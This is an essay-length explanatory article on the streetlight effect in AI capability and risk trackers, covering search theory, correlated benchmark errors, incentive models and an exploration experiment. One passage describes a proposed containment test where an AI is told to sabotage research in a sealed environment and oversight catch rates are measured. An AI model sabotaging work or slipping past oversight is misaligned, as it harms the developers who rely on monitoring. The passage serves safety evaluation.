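# The streetlight effect in AI indicator sets

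## What AI indicator sets are, and what the streetlight effect claims about them

An AI indicator set, or tracker, is a group of measurements that one organisation publishes and updates together. Each measurement, or indicator, is a quantity people watch because they think it bears on how capable AI systems are becoming or how much harm they could do. Critics hold that these sets consist largely of scores on public tests and estimates of the computing that went into each model, because both are easy to collect. They say the sets leave out signals that matter more but are harder to collect: how well AI companies guard their systems, how much AI helps people with real tasks, and what people do with it in practice. They call this fault the streetlight effect, which means searching or measuring where it is easiest instead of where the answer is most likely to be.

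### Who relies on indicator sets

Forecasters need measurements taken the same way every year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls for standard metrics that would signal a large shift in capability. It notes that the research organisation Epoch AI already keeps a database of trends in compute, hardware efficiency, power consumption and training costs. It also proposes tracking three things that would take more work: the share of AI research that AI agents now carry out, how models perform in their developers' own tests for dangerous abilities, and how far autonomous agents have spread into safety-relevant work.

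Governments want to know when to step in. *The Closing Window* (2026), an analysis of how states could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that governments should act before anyone builds a catastrophically dangerous system and before AI can automate AI research. It also warns that benchmarks often miss important capabilities, so officials struggle to judge the level of risk from a score. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma": early action can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) points out that journalists also rely on benchmark scores, drawing on leaderboards when they report on the overall state of AI.

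Developers use indicators to decide when their own models need stronger safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company that defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company intends to test its most powerful models regularly with "early warning evaluations". A score above the alert threshold means that a model may reach a critical level before the next round of testing. If the tests miss the relevant ability, the company gets no alert and carries on as before. The paper's raters gave the company half marks for its monitoring and asked it to also monitor risk indicators other than capabilities.

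### What the indicators measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as the mathematics problems in GSM8K, on which evaluators score AI systems in the same way. People also use the word more loosely. Sanmi Koyejo observes in *Compass and certificate* that it can mean the tasks, the scoring rule, the public comparison between models, or a pass mark on which a decision depends. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) explains that researchers like benchmarks because they are reproducible, the same for everyone, easy to set up and inexpensive to run many times.

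Much of that convenience comes from automatic grading, in which a program, rather than a person, checks each result against a known answer or test. The program can compare final answers to a mathematics problem, or run the code from a coding task to see whether it works. In *Position*, Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) place the rise of this method between 1987 and 2012, when funders, most notably the American defence research agency DARPA, steered the field away from disputes about the nature of intelligence and towards shared datasets with automated scoring.

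Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reports that it has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, which is a fourfold rise each year and roughly a thousandfold rise in five. Because compute is an input, a large figure shows that a developer spent heavily on a model but doesn't show what the model can do.

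Uplift is how much better people do a task with AI than without it. For harmful tasks, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) expresses it as a ratio, U = HAI / H, where HAI is people's performance with AI and H is their performance alone. If 20 per cent of unaided participants complete a laboratory procedure and 50 per cent of those with AI do, U is 2.5. The ratio has no unit, so researchers can compare it across tasks, but it doesn't show the starting level, and a rise from 1 per cent to 2.5 per cent gives the same figure. Researchers usually measure uplift with a randomised controlled trial, in which they randomly select which participants get the AI.

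Organisations define the word differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) finds that a paper from the research institute RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from AI, that the UK's AI Safety Institute ties it to harmful tasks by bad actors, and that OpenAI has used it for the difference between one version of a model and the next. RAND's broad sense is the one that matters for a general tracker.

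Laboratory security posture is how well an AI developer can keep intruders out and its own AI agents contained. For intruders, one would want to know whether a capable thief could copy the files that make up a model. To test containment, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose instructing an AI system to sabotage research inside a sealed copy of the company's working environment, then measuring the share of attempts that the company's oversight catches. They rate the experiment's feasibility as low to moderate because the company has to build the copy, prepare a model that misbehaves on request and log everything that happens.

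Usage data, or telemetry, are records of what people and agents do with a deployed AI system. The best-known figures are head counts, such as the estimate by Bengio and colleagues that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. Head counts don't show what people use the systems for. More informative records, such as the share of a company's code changes that AI agents make, are harder for outsiders to get.

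### The lost keys

The streetlight effect takes its name from a joke. A policeman helps a drunk man search for his keys under a streetlight, then asks whether he is sure he lost them there. The man says he lost them in the park, but is searching under the streetlight because he can see there.

A similar story that seems older is told about Nasreddin, the wise fool of folktales from the Middle East and Central Asia, who loses a ring in a dark room and looks for it in the yard. The Persian version is undated, so it is plausible but not proven that the modern joke descends from it. The earliest example in American print known to Garson O'Toole, who posted *Joke* (2013) to an American Dialect Society mailing list, appeared in the *Boston Herald* on 24 May 1924. In that version, a man on his hands and knees in Copley Square looks for a two-dollar bill that he dropped on Atlantic Avenue, and there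 is no mention of drink. A 1945 joke dictionary has the drunk, the policeman and the lamppost together. O'Toole suspects that the drunkenness was added to explain the searcher's casual attitude to the facts.

The philosopher Abraham Kaplan brought the story into the methodology of social science in *The Conduct of Inquiry* (1964), calling it "the principle of the drunkard's search". He first applied it to philosophers of science, who he thought were refining a tidy reconstruction of scientific reasoning when they should have asked whether it helped explain how scientists actually reason. He then applied it to behavioural science, where he thought the same principle spoiled much of the effort.

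Later writers have repeated the second, wider charge. An ethnographer in The New Republic uses it to explain why so much research on unequal school results takes place in classrooms, where children are easy to study, and so little in their homes. According to Columbia Business School, its marketing professor Oded Netzer similarly worries that firms may rely too heavily on online advertising because clicks are easier to track than the effect of a poster.

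Noam Chomsky drew a more forgiving moral from the same joke, saying that science looks where the light is because it has no other choice. Whether the searcher is a fool depends on the odds of finding the keys and on how much effort it would take to light the park, which formal models of search can make precise. Unlike the drunk, who knows where he dropped his keys, people who compile AI indicator sets don't know for certain where the next danger lies, so a critic has to show that the unlit area holds something worth finding.

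### Two other faults that look similar

People often confuse the streetlight effect with Goodhart's law and with poor construct validity. Suppose a government wants to know whether AI makes it easier for an untrained person to carry out dangerous laboratory work. The streetlight effect occurs if a tracker instead reports a model's score on written biology questions because a trial with people would cost too much. Even if the test measures biology knowledge very well, the government still doesn't know whether AI makes the laboratory work easier.

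Construct validity is whether a test measures what its makers say it measures. A test titled "practical laboratory skill" that rewarded textbook recall would lack it, whatever else the tracker contained. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) puts the question as "does this test really measure what I want it to?" There is reason to think that many benchmarks do badly on this. Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences and concluded that very few evaluate capabilities rigorously. That finding is about the quality of tests, though, and a tracker could replace every weak benchmark with a sound one and still have nothing on security or usage.

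Goodhart's law concerns how a measure's usefulness changes over time. In the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In the laboratory example, the written test might have tracked practical ability quite well until developers began training their models to score highly on it.

These problems have different repairs. A tracker that suffers from the streetlight effect needs another indicator, a test with poor construct validity needs new questions, and a score that developers have trained towards may need questions that they cannot see in advance. The problems can overlap, however. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns against "narrow proxies that are easy to score", which amounts to a streetlight effect inside a single test. In an indicator set, the effect concerns which quantities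 the tracker includes at all.

Whether an indicator is a sensible choice also depends on the decision it informs. Koyejo recalls an experiment in which researchers built a new test set for ImageNet, a standard image recognition benchmark. Accuracy fell by eleven to fourteen percentage points, but the order of the models hardly changed. The old scores were therefore a fair guide for researchers comparing methods, but a poor one for anyone who needed to know how often a system would be right. So a coverage gap, meaning something that decisions depend on but no indicator in a set measures, exists only relative to some decision.

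### The claim in three parts

Ehud Reiter states the critics' case plainly in *Benchmarks distract us from what matters*. He complains that the field prefers cheap and easy evaluations, piles up tests of similar abilities and neglects whatever is hard to measure. These are three claims, and each needs its own evidence. A tracker can have redundant tests without important gaps, or the reverse, and any gaps may have causes other than cost.

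1. Duplication: the cheap indicators in a tracker largely repeat one another.
2. Omission: trackers leave out costly indicators on which decisions depend.
3. Cost: trackers leave those indicators out because they are expensive to collect.

Duplication can be measured statistically. If models that do well on one benchmark nearly always do well on the others, and models with more training compute do well on all of them, a tracker with twenty such benchmarks provides far fewer than twenty independent pieces of information. Reiter gives the example of HELM Capabilities, a Stanford collection of tests that aimed at diversity but included both MMLU-Pro and GPQA, which he thinks measure much the same thing. This is an expert's impression that could be tested by checking correlations across many models, and rankings that changed markedly between indicators would count against it. Overlap can also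 be useful, because a second indicator can expose a fault in the first, and two indicators that have moved together so far may later diverge.

To support the omission claim, someone has to count what trackers contain and find little on security, uplift or usage, and also show that these missing signals carry information that the easily gathered ones lack. If benchmark scores closely predicted the results of trials with people, a tracker could skip the trials and lose very little. *Reality Check* (2025) doubts that they could, and says that arguably the greatest weakness of benchmarks is that they ignore how people use AI and act on its output. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise argues that data on usage and economic impact are slower and harder to gather but generally more meaningful. Both give reasons to expect that the missing signals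 would add information, but neither measures how much.

Cost is the hardest of the three to establish, since a missing indicator looks the same whatever the reason for its absence. Reiter gives one example, saying that evaluators often choose HumanEval, a simple coding benchmark, over the more meaningful SWE-bench because SWE-bench is complex and expensive to run. Both benchmarks are public, so secrecy cannot explain the choice. But this is a choice between two automatically graded tests, and it doesn't show that expense also explains why a tracker has no data on laboratory security.

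### Secrecy and incentives as rival reasons

One rival explanation is secrecy. An indicator is highly sensitive if publishing it could harm or embarrass whoever holds the data, and such an indicator may stay hidden even if it is easy to measure. Chan and colleagues rate feasibility and sensitivity separately for the metrics they propose, which makes the two explanations easier to tell apart. For example, they consider it relatively straightforward for a company to work out what share of its AI research spending goes on compute, but they also list that figure as a candidate for confidential reporting to governments. If such a figure is never published, the difficulty of measuring it is a poor explanation.

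Secrecy can be mistaken for high collection cost, because collection cost includes the cost of access, which is very high for an outsider when a figure is secret. The fair comparison is what a reading costs the party that already holds the data. If that cost is small, the obstacle is secrecy. A company sharing a figure with a regulator or auditor while withholding it from everyone else would be evidence of secrecy. Cost would be the likelier obstacle if an indicator appeared in trackers soon after a funder paid for it or a cheaper method arrived, with no change in what companies must disclose.

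The other rival explanation is that developers have an incentive to publish flattering numbers. Chan and colleagues expect companies to share strong benchmark results for marketing and recruitment, while weak results may go unpublished. A test costs the same whether the result is strong or weak, and the result would reveal as much to a competitor about how the company works. Selective reporting, where the same company publishes a given score when it is high and drops it when it is low, would therefore point to this incentive. If companies published good and bad results alike, the incentive explanation would be much weaker.

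More than one reason can apply to a single indicator. A trial that compares AI systems alone against human-AI teams needs skilled participants, who are expensive. It might also show that the teams do far better, which Chan and colleagues note could undermine a company's marketing of its AI agents. A grant would pay for the participants, but a company that ran the trial would still have a reason to withhold an unwelcome result.

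## Theory: when looking where it is easy to look is a mistake

In the 1960s mathematicians worked out how a searcher should divide effort between a place that is easy to search and a place where the object more probably lies. Hall (1976), in *Sequential Search with Random Overlook Probabilities*, credits the rule to four people who found it independently: Richard Bellman, David Blackwell, William Black and Joseph Kadane. The searcher should always look next in the place with the highest value of

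(probability that the object is there × chance that one look spots it if it is there) ÷ cost of the look.

### The keys, with numbers

Suppose a man thinks there is a 0.2 probability that his keys are under the lamp and a 0.8 probability that they are in the dark park. If they are under the lamp, each minute of looking there gives him a 0.5 chance of spotting them. If they are in the park, the chance is 0.05. A minute of looking takes the same effort in both places, so for now he can ignore effort.

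In the first minute, his chance of finding the keys is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 under the lamp and 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 in the park, so he should start under the lamp. If he finds nothing, a second minute there adds half as much to his overall chance, 0.05, because it helps only if the keys are under the lamp and he missed them the first time. That is still more than the 0.04 he would gain by searching the park. A third minute under the lamp would add only 0.025, so it would be a mistake to stay there rather than cross to the park.

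Once in the park, he should search there for ten minutes, because each fruitless minute lowers the value of the next by only a twentieth. He should then return to the lamp for one minute. By the end of minute twelve, this plan gives him a 47 per cent chance of having found the keys, compared with 20 per cent if he stays under the lamp throughout and 37 per cent if he goes straight to the park. By the same reasoning, an organisation was not wrong to begin its tracker with benchmarks, and refusing to use any would probably work less well than combining them with indicators that cost more to collect.

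Black (1965), in *Discrete Sequential Search*, proves the rule using a graph with total spending on the horizontal axis and the probability of having found the object on the vertical axis. Each look adds a triangle whose base is the cost of the look and whose height is the probability that this look finds the object. For the nth look in place i, the height is pᵢ(1 − mᵢ)mᵢⁿ⁻¹, where pᵢ is the starting probability that the object is in place i and mᵢ is the chance that a look there misses it. Because the searcher pays for a look only if every earlier look failed, the expected cost of the search equals the area of the triangles plus the area above them. Every plan with a finite expected cost has the same triangles in some order, so the first area is fixed, and putting the steepest triangles first minimizes the second. Steepness is height divided by base, which is the ratio in the rule. This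 order is always feasible because repeated looks in one place give flatter and flatter triangles, so the plan never requires the third look in a place before the second.

Black also shows that an optimal plan never permanently abandons a place, because the object might be there and the search would then never end. This result assumes that the searcher continues until he finds the object and never runs out of money, so it does not show that a tracker with a limited budget is wrong to permanently ignore laboratory security or usage.

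### What cost can excuse

Kadane (1967), in *The Role of the Neyman-Pearson Lemma In the Theory of Discrete Search*, works out how a searcher with a fixed budget can maximise the chance of finding the object. The solution uses the same ratio. The searcher takes every look whose ratio is above some threshold and none whose ratio is below it. If the budget is small, an expensive place may have no look above the threshold, and the searcher is then right to leave it unsearched.

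Suppose that a minute in the park uses 100 units of the man's search budget and a minute under the lamp uses one. The park's first minute is now worth 0.0004 per unit, so he should spend eight minutes under the lamp instead of two before he crosses. The hundredfold increase adds only six minutes because the lamp's value halves with every failure. If he has only 50 units and cannot search the park for half a minute, he has to stay under the lamp, and doing so is not a mistake. Kadane notes that when looks are indivisible in this way, the task becomes similar to the knapsack problem, the standard puzzle of filling a bag of limited size with the most valuable set of items.

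A small organisation that compiles a tracker may well be in this position. But suppose ten such organisations have 50 units each and all search under the lamp. They spend 500 units in total, and their joint chance of finding the keys is still 20 per cent. The same money would buy the eight useful minutes under the lamp and four in the park, for a chance of about 35 per cent. Collection cost could therefore justify each tracker's choice even though the field as a whole spends its budget badly.

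Set-up costs complicate this because Kadane's proof requires that the return per unit of cost never rises from one look to the next in the same place. Suppose a minute again costs the same everywhere, but the park is a ten-minute walk away. The first minute of searching there now takes eleven minutes and gives the man a chance of about 0.004 per minute, which is less than the fifth minute under the lamp. If he compared only the next look in each place, he would therefore stay under the lamp for five minutes. But if he walked to the park and searched for twenty minutes, he would have a 51 per cent chance of success, or 0.017 for each minute of the trip, which is more than the fourth minute under the lamp offers. He should therefore leave after the third minute if he has enough time for the trip.

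Uplift trials have set-up costs of this kind. Researchers running their first trial must recruit participants, design the tasks and obtain approvals, and much of that work carries over to the second. An organisation that each year picks the single reading that would add most for its cost could therefore keep choosing benchmarks for too long. *The Discrete Sequential Search Problem with Nonrandom Cost and Overlook Probabilities* treats the general case, in which the cost of a look and the chance of missing the target can change every time, and gives the conditions under which an optimal plan exists.

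### Where the search model fits trackers badly

Black assumes a single stationary object and a searcher who knows the costs, the starting probabilities and the chances of a miss. People who compile trackers know the costs roughly and have to guess the rest.

Some of this ignorance matters little. Hall found conditions under which a similar rule remains optimal even when the chances of a miss are random. Disagreement about the starting probabilities also matters less than one might expect, at least in the example with the keys. A sceptic who gave the park a probability of only 0.1 should still leave the lamp after seven minutes. He and the man who gave it 0.8 would disagree about when to cross, but neither should stay for an hour.

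It is harder to say what the object is. A man looking for his keys recognises them when he sees them and stops, but somebody tracking AI may be looking for several things, such as signs that models help amateurs to make weapons or that AI has begun to automate AI research, and finding one does not end the search for the others. A high score on a biology test may also be a false alarm, which Black's model does not allow for. And the rule maximises the chance of finding something, regardless of its value. *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop* covers a searcher who may give up at any time and whose reward depends on where the object is found. If all the rewards are equal, the best plan is always either to look where the ratio is highest or to stop, but if they differ, the best plan may never search the place with the highest ratio. A government that cared only about intrusions at AI companies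 might therefore have no use for a cheap mathematics benchmark, even if it detected progress in mathematics very efficiently.

The fact that the object can move partly supports existing trackers. Even if last year's models showed no dangerous ability on a test, this year's may, so each new model restores some of the value of looking under the lamp. It is therefore sensible to run one easy-to-run test routinely on every new model, but the rule counts against running ten similar tests on the same model.

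The rule probably overstates the value of those ten tests. The example assumes that each miss is independent, so if the keys are under the lamp, a second minute of searching is as likely to find them as the first. But if the man missed them because they had fallen down a drain, searching longer would not help. Benchmarks can share a blind spot in the same way, and a theory of correlated errors shows how much less informative this makes each additional benchmark.

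### Why a tenth similar benchmark adds little

Imagine n benchmarks that all estimate the same quantity, say how useful a model is for office work. Each gives the true value plus an error. The errors have a variance of 1, variance being the average squared size of an error around its mean, and any two of them have a correlation of r. If r is 0 they are unrelated, and if r is 1 they are identical. The mean of the n benchmarks then has an error variance of

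(1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

This follows from the variance of the sum of the errors, which consists of n variances of 1 and n(n − 1) covariances of r. Taking the mean divides that variance by n².

With r = 0.8, the error variance is 1 for one benchmark, 0.82 for ten combined, and 0.80 for infinitely many. Adding to the ten a single signal with unrelated errors, such as a trial with people, lowers the combined variance to 0.58, even when that signal has a variance of 2, twice that of any one benchmark. Adding more benchmarks instead could not lower it below 0.80.

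This happens because each benchmark's error has two parts, one shared by all the benchmarks, with a variance of 0.8, and one specific to that benchmark, with a variance of 0.2. Averaging shrinks the specific part but not the shared part. If every benchmark consists of tidy questions with all the facts supplied, while office work is untidy, then all their estimates of performance on office work will be off in the same direction.

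The table gives the result for other correlations. All of these numbers are illustrative, and none comes from measurements of real benchmarks.

| Error correlation r | Ten benchmarks | Infinitely many benchmarks | Ten benchmarks plus one independent signal of variance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.58 |

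The last column assumes that each reading is weighted in proportion to its precision, which is one divided by its variance. The ten benchmarks count as one reading, and the new signal gets a weight of 29 per cent when r is 0.8. A plain average of all eleven would give it only 9 per cent, and the variance would be 0.69. An organisation that adds a costly indicator to an index and weights everything equally would therefore lose almost half of the benefit in this case.

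Clemen and Winkler (1985) show in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as some smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper bounds on precision "tend to be remarkably low". They give particular attention to normally distributed errors, which they consider a reasonable approximation in many practical cases. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, give the equivalent number of independent sources as J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) for J sources with a correlation of ρ. Ten benchmarks with a correlation of 0.8 are therefore equivalent to 1.22 independent ones, and adding more with the same correlation could never raise that above 1.25. Jacobs (1995) reaches a similar result in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* and concludes that people who train a group of expert systems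 should try to make the systems' outputs relatively independent.

Broomell and Budescu also describe earlier work by Robin Hogarth, who showed that adding an expert whose opinions lower a panel's average correlation can be better than adding the expert with the best individual record. This supports the critics of AI trackers on one point, since an indicator that looks worse than a benchmark on its own may still be the better addition.

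But the benefit depends heavily on the new signal's errors being independent of the benchmarks' errors. Suppose that its errors have a correlation of 0.5 with those of each benchmark, perhaps because the trial gave its participants the same tidy questions. Even with the best possible weights, the combined variance is 0.81, compared with 0.58 if the errors were independent, so the money spent on the new signal has bought almost no improvement.

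### Correlated scores and correlated errors

The formula needs the correlation between errors, which nobody knows for AI benchmarks. Public data only lets us calculate the correlation between scores, and this can be high even when the errors are unrelated, just as two accurate thermometers agree because both are right. Suppose that models differ in usefulness with a variance of 4, and that each benchmark adds an unrelated error with a variance of 1. The scores on any two benchmarks will then have a correlation of 4/5, or 0.8, although the correlation between their errors is zero. Averaging ten of these benchmarks would cut the error variance to 0.10, but someone who used 0.8 as r in the formula would conclude that it was 0.82.

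The same difficulty affects the correlations between experts' opinions that Broomell and Budescu collect from studies of human experts. These range from 0.60 for *Time* magazine staff forecasting advertising pages to between 0.84 and 0.97 in sports forecasting. They may be high because the experts share mistakes, or because they all know their subject.

Separating the two requires comparing the benchmarks with the truth, or with something close to it, such as how people perform with the model at work. Trackers are accused of leaving out this kind of measurement. Correlations among benchmark scores therefore can't show by themselves how much the benchmarks duplicate one another for a given decision. They can show that the benchmarks rank models alike, which is enough for a reader who only wants the ranking.

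Low correlations can also mislead. In Broomell and Budescu's model, two judges agree less when they weigh the evidence differently or when they are unreliable. An indicator that moves differently from the others in a tracker may therefore carry new information or may just be noisy.

Without a measurement of the error correlation, one could try to estimate it. De Kluyver, Carraway and Pessemier (1985), in *Evaluating correlated outcomes and sources of new information*, found that different assumptions about correlation can lead to contradictory conclusions about what extra information is worth, and they want analysts to state their assumptions. Asking people for estimates shows some promise. In experiments by Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000), in *Assessing dependence*, correlations that people estimated directly varied less than those derived from other kinds of question, and training improved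 performance somewhat. *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* reports that averaging the estimates of several experts improves accuracy much more than having one expert use several methods. A tracker could publish such an estimate next to its index, but specialists who all learned about AI from the same leaderboards might well make correlated errors in estimating it.

### Rewards for what others can measure

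The models so far leave out the incentives of developers, who care how measurements turn out and produce many of the results that trackers repeat. The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied what happens when an employer can measure only part of a job in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*.

The model's main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder. Opponents expect them to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing, which the tests don't cover, and would prefer a fixed salary. In the model, a worker divides effort between tasks and personally bears the burden of that effort. The employer sees a noisy signal of effort on some of the tasks and pays a base wage plus a bonus for each unit of the signal. When the tasks compete for the worker's attention, a larger bonus for the measured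 one draws effort away from the others.

In one version, this effect is so strong that it is best to pay no bonus. A homeowner hires a builder and can measure whether he finishes on time but not how much care he takes. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the builder finds an hour on either task equally tiring, that he is willing to do some work without a bonus, and that a job done with no care is worthless. Any bonus for speed, however small, then leads him to spend all his time on speed and none on care. With a fixed wage, he doesn't mind how he divides his hours, so he will do as the homeowner asks.

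The effect is weaker when the tasks compete less. If the signal has no noise, the best bonus is

B₁ − B₂ × d,

where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task, and d is the amount of unmeasured effort that each extra unit of measured effort pushes out. With both values at 1, a d of one half gives a bonus of 0.5, and a d of 1 gives none. If the tasks help each other, d is negative and the employer should pay a bonus of more than 1. Among teachers, this would be the case if lessons in basic skills made it easier to teach hard thinking.

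For an AI developer, the measured task is raising public benchmark scores, which can bring customers, investors and press coverage. The unmeasured tasks include guarding the AI model's files, running uplift trials with people and studying how customers use the system. If the same engineers and computers could do any of this work, the theory predicts that bigger rewards for scores will reduce the unmeasured work. If the tasks help each other, it predicts the opposite. For example, a sealed environment built for running agents on coding benchmarks could also be used to test containment. Which case applies is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between security and uplift trials.

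Some assumptions fit developers badly. No single employer sets their rewards, so nobody can cut the bonus for benchmark scores when it does harm. Holmstrom and Milgrom's evidence is also indirect. They cite studies by Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein, who found that electronics firms tended to employ their own sales staff, instead of hiring independent agents, where individual sales were hard to measure. That fits the theory, but it concerns the contracts firms choose and doesn't show workers shifting their effort.

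The larger problem is that the model is about effort, while the suspicion about developers is partly about disclosure. In the model the employer always sees the signal, but a developer can run a test and keep the result private. Holmstrom and Milgrom come closest to this in a footnote on workers who manipulate the measure itself. They mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who gave her pupils the answers to a state test in 1989, which is more trouble than withholding a score.

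The multitask model can explain why developers might not run an unflattering trial, because their staff are rewarded more for other work. Explaining why developers would run the trial and then not publish the result requires a model of selection. Suppose a developer runs five equally accurate tests with unrelated errors and publishes only the best result. On average, that result overstates the truth by 1.16 standard deviations of the error, even if every test is run honestly. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the overstatement falls to 0.52 standard deviations because the results differ less from one another. Funding more tests would increase this bias if the developer could still choose which results to publish.

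## Experiments and records from outside AI

The search rule covers one person working alone, but organisations that track AI work side by side and can copy each other's published figures. Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024) study searchers in this position in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, an economics working paper revised in June 2025. They argue that accurate data about a fairly good option can leave a whole group worse off than having no data. Their evidence is a mathematical model, a laboratory experiment and forty years of records on the search for disease genes.

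### A group that settles for second best

In the model's worked example, five people choose among five projects over two periods. Each project has a 0.2 probability of being worth 15, a 0.1 probability of being worth 6 and a 0.7 probability of being worth nothing. Everyone knows these probabilities but not what each project is worth. They choose in turn and can see the earlier choices. After the first period, everyone learns the value of every project that anyone chose, and then they all choose again. Each person receives the full value of their project in both periods, however many others chose it.

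Without any data at the start, the projects all look alike, so the five people each try a different one. A first choice is worth 3.6 on average (0.1 × 6 + 0.2 × 15). The chance that at least one of the five projects is worth 15 is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent, and the chance that the best is worth 6 is 16 per cent. In the second period everyone moves to the best project, which is worth 11.0 on average, so each person expects about 14.6 in total.

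Now suppose that everyone learns before the game starts that one project is worth 6. A person who chooses it twice gets 12. A person who is the only one to try an unknown project first can expect 3.6 in the first period and 7.8 in the second, because they can go back to the known project if they are unlucky. The total is 11.4, which is less than 12, so they choose the known project. Everyone reasons the same way, so each person gets 12 and nobody finds a project worth 15.

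The data would have helped a group that could make a binding agreement. If all five had agreed to try unknown projects first, each could have expected 14.9. But any one member could then have expected 17.3 by breaking the agreement, taking the 6 in the first period and waiting for the other four to report their findings. Economists call this free riding. The person who explores bears the whole loss from a bad choice, but everyone gets the information.

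The known project does this damage only if its value falls in a fairly narrow middle range, between about 5.5 and 7.5 with the other numbers unchanged. If it is worth less, somebody will explore anyway, and if it is worth more, the group does well to settle for it. If it had been worthless, the five would have ignored it, tried the other four projects and expected 13.5 each.

Hoelzemann and colleagues also consider rivalry, meaning a limit on how many people can profit from the same project. A tighter limit forces more people to look elsewhere, which makes the group more likely to find the best project.

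### Gems behind mountains

To see whether people behave like this, the team ran an online experiment in December 2024 with 180 participants recruited from a pool of students in Vienna. Groups of five played a total of 720 rounds. In each round they faced five mountains, each hiding a topaz (60 per cent probability), a ruby (20 per cent) or a diamond (20 per cent). In one version a topaz was worth 1, a ruby 6 and a diamond 11. Some groups saw what one mountain contained before they started, and others saw nothing.

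The main results come from the 480 rounds, with 120 participants, in which any number of players could share a gem's full value.

| What players saw at the start | Earnings as a share of the maximum | Unknown mountains explored | Rounds with a diamond in which somebody found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73% | 83% | 100% |
| A topaz | 75% | 89% | 100% |
| A ruby | 68% | 45% | 46% |
| A diamond | 99% | 3% | 100% |

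After adjusting for differences between sessions and payoffs, Hoelzemann and colleagues estimate that showing a ruby cut exploration by 38.6 percentage points, the chance of finding a diamond by 56 per cent, and group earnings by about 5 per cent. Earnings fell so little because a ruby pays more than half as much as a diamond and players could collect it immediately. In the first period, groups that saw a ruby earned more than groups with no data, but in the second they fell behind by more than they had gained.

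The model predicts that nobody will explore after seeing a ruby, yet groups still explored almost half of the unknown mountains. Attitudes to risk explain some of this exploration. The least risk-averse quarter of players were about 17 percentage points more likely than the rest to pass over the ruby in the first period.

The other 60 participants played with rivalry. When only the first three players to choose a mountain got paid, a visible ruby reduced exploration by 20 points and the chance of finding a diamond by 24 points, but had no detectable effect on earnings. When only the first player got paid, the ruby made no difference to exploration or discovery. This was nearly inevitable, because five players who cannot share five mountains have to spread out. The result when three could be paid is more informative, but it rests on only 30 people, and the estimate for diamonds is statistically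 weak.

### The search for disease genes

Scientists looking for the gene that causes a disease have more than 19,000 candidates. In 1982 a study found a moderate link between Tangier disease, which causes extremely low HDL cholesterol, and the gene APOA1. Researchers concentrated on that gene, and scientists didn't identify the real cause, ABCA1, until 1999. Early studies of Gardner syndrome, a disorder of the colon, found only weak links. Researchers searched more widely and found the responsible gene in 1991, although the two diseases received a similar number of publications.

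Two diseases are limited evidence, so Hoelzemann and colleagues used DisGeNET, a database that scores how strongly the evidence links each gene to each disease. They classed the bottom 60 per cent of scores as weak, the next 30 per cent as middling and the top 10 per cent as breakthroughs. Then they recorded the best gene scientists had found for each disease before 2000 and looked at what had happened by 2019.

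The paper's main comparison covers 4,760 diseases. Those with a middling early lead were 10.5 percentage points less likely to have a breakthrough than those with only weak leads, and their breakthroughs took 1.7 years longer. The abstract and introduction give larger figures, 16 percentage points and an average delay of 2.8 years. These match an appendix regression that leaves out diseases with 25 or fewer publications, so they describe the better-studied diseases rather than the full sample.

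A plain comparison can't rule out that diseases with middling leads are simply harder, so the team looked for something that affected which genes scientists studied first but was unrelated to how hard the disease was. Many human genes have a counterpart in laboratory mice, which makes them cheaper to study. These genes appear in the literature 2.6 years earlier than others, and scientists were about 27 per cent more likely to have explored them before 2000. The team argues that whether these genes turn out to be middling leads for a particular disease is effectively a matter of chance. For each disease, they used the share of these genes that were middling to predict whether the best early lead would be middling, then compared outcomes using that prediction.

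This method, called instrumental variables, gives a drop of 60 percentage points and a delay of 15.9 years. These numbers are not a better estimate of the same effect, because the comparison group now includes diseases for which scientists had already found a top-scoring gene before 2000, and those diseases have a breakthrough by definition. Also, if more of a disease's convenient genes are middling, fewer of them may be top-scoring, which could make breakthroughs rarer wherever scientists looked. The scores also depend on attention, since DisGeNET awards points for the number of publications on a gene and for evidence from mice.

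The evidence that a middling lead narrows the search is much stronger than the evidence that it affects breakthroughs. After scientists found the first middling gene for a disease, the number of new genes they explored per paper fell by 24 per cent, with no sign of a decline beforehand. This result holds when the team changes its definitions. The effect on breakthroughs shrinks to about 2 percentage points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, if the early period ends in 1995 instead of 2000, or if only the top 5 per cent of scores count as breakthroughs. Among diseases that had a breakthrough by 2019, the delay is 0.7 years, also indistinguishable from zero. That comparison matters because some of the other diseases may have had no breakthrough gene to find.

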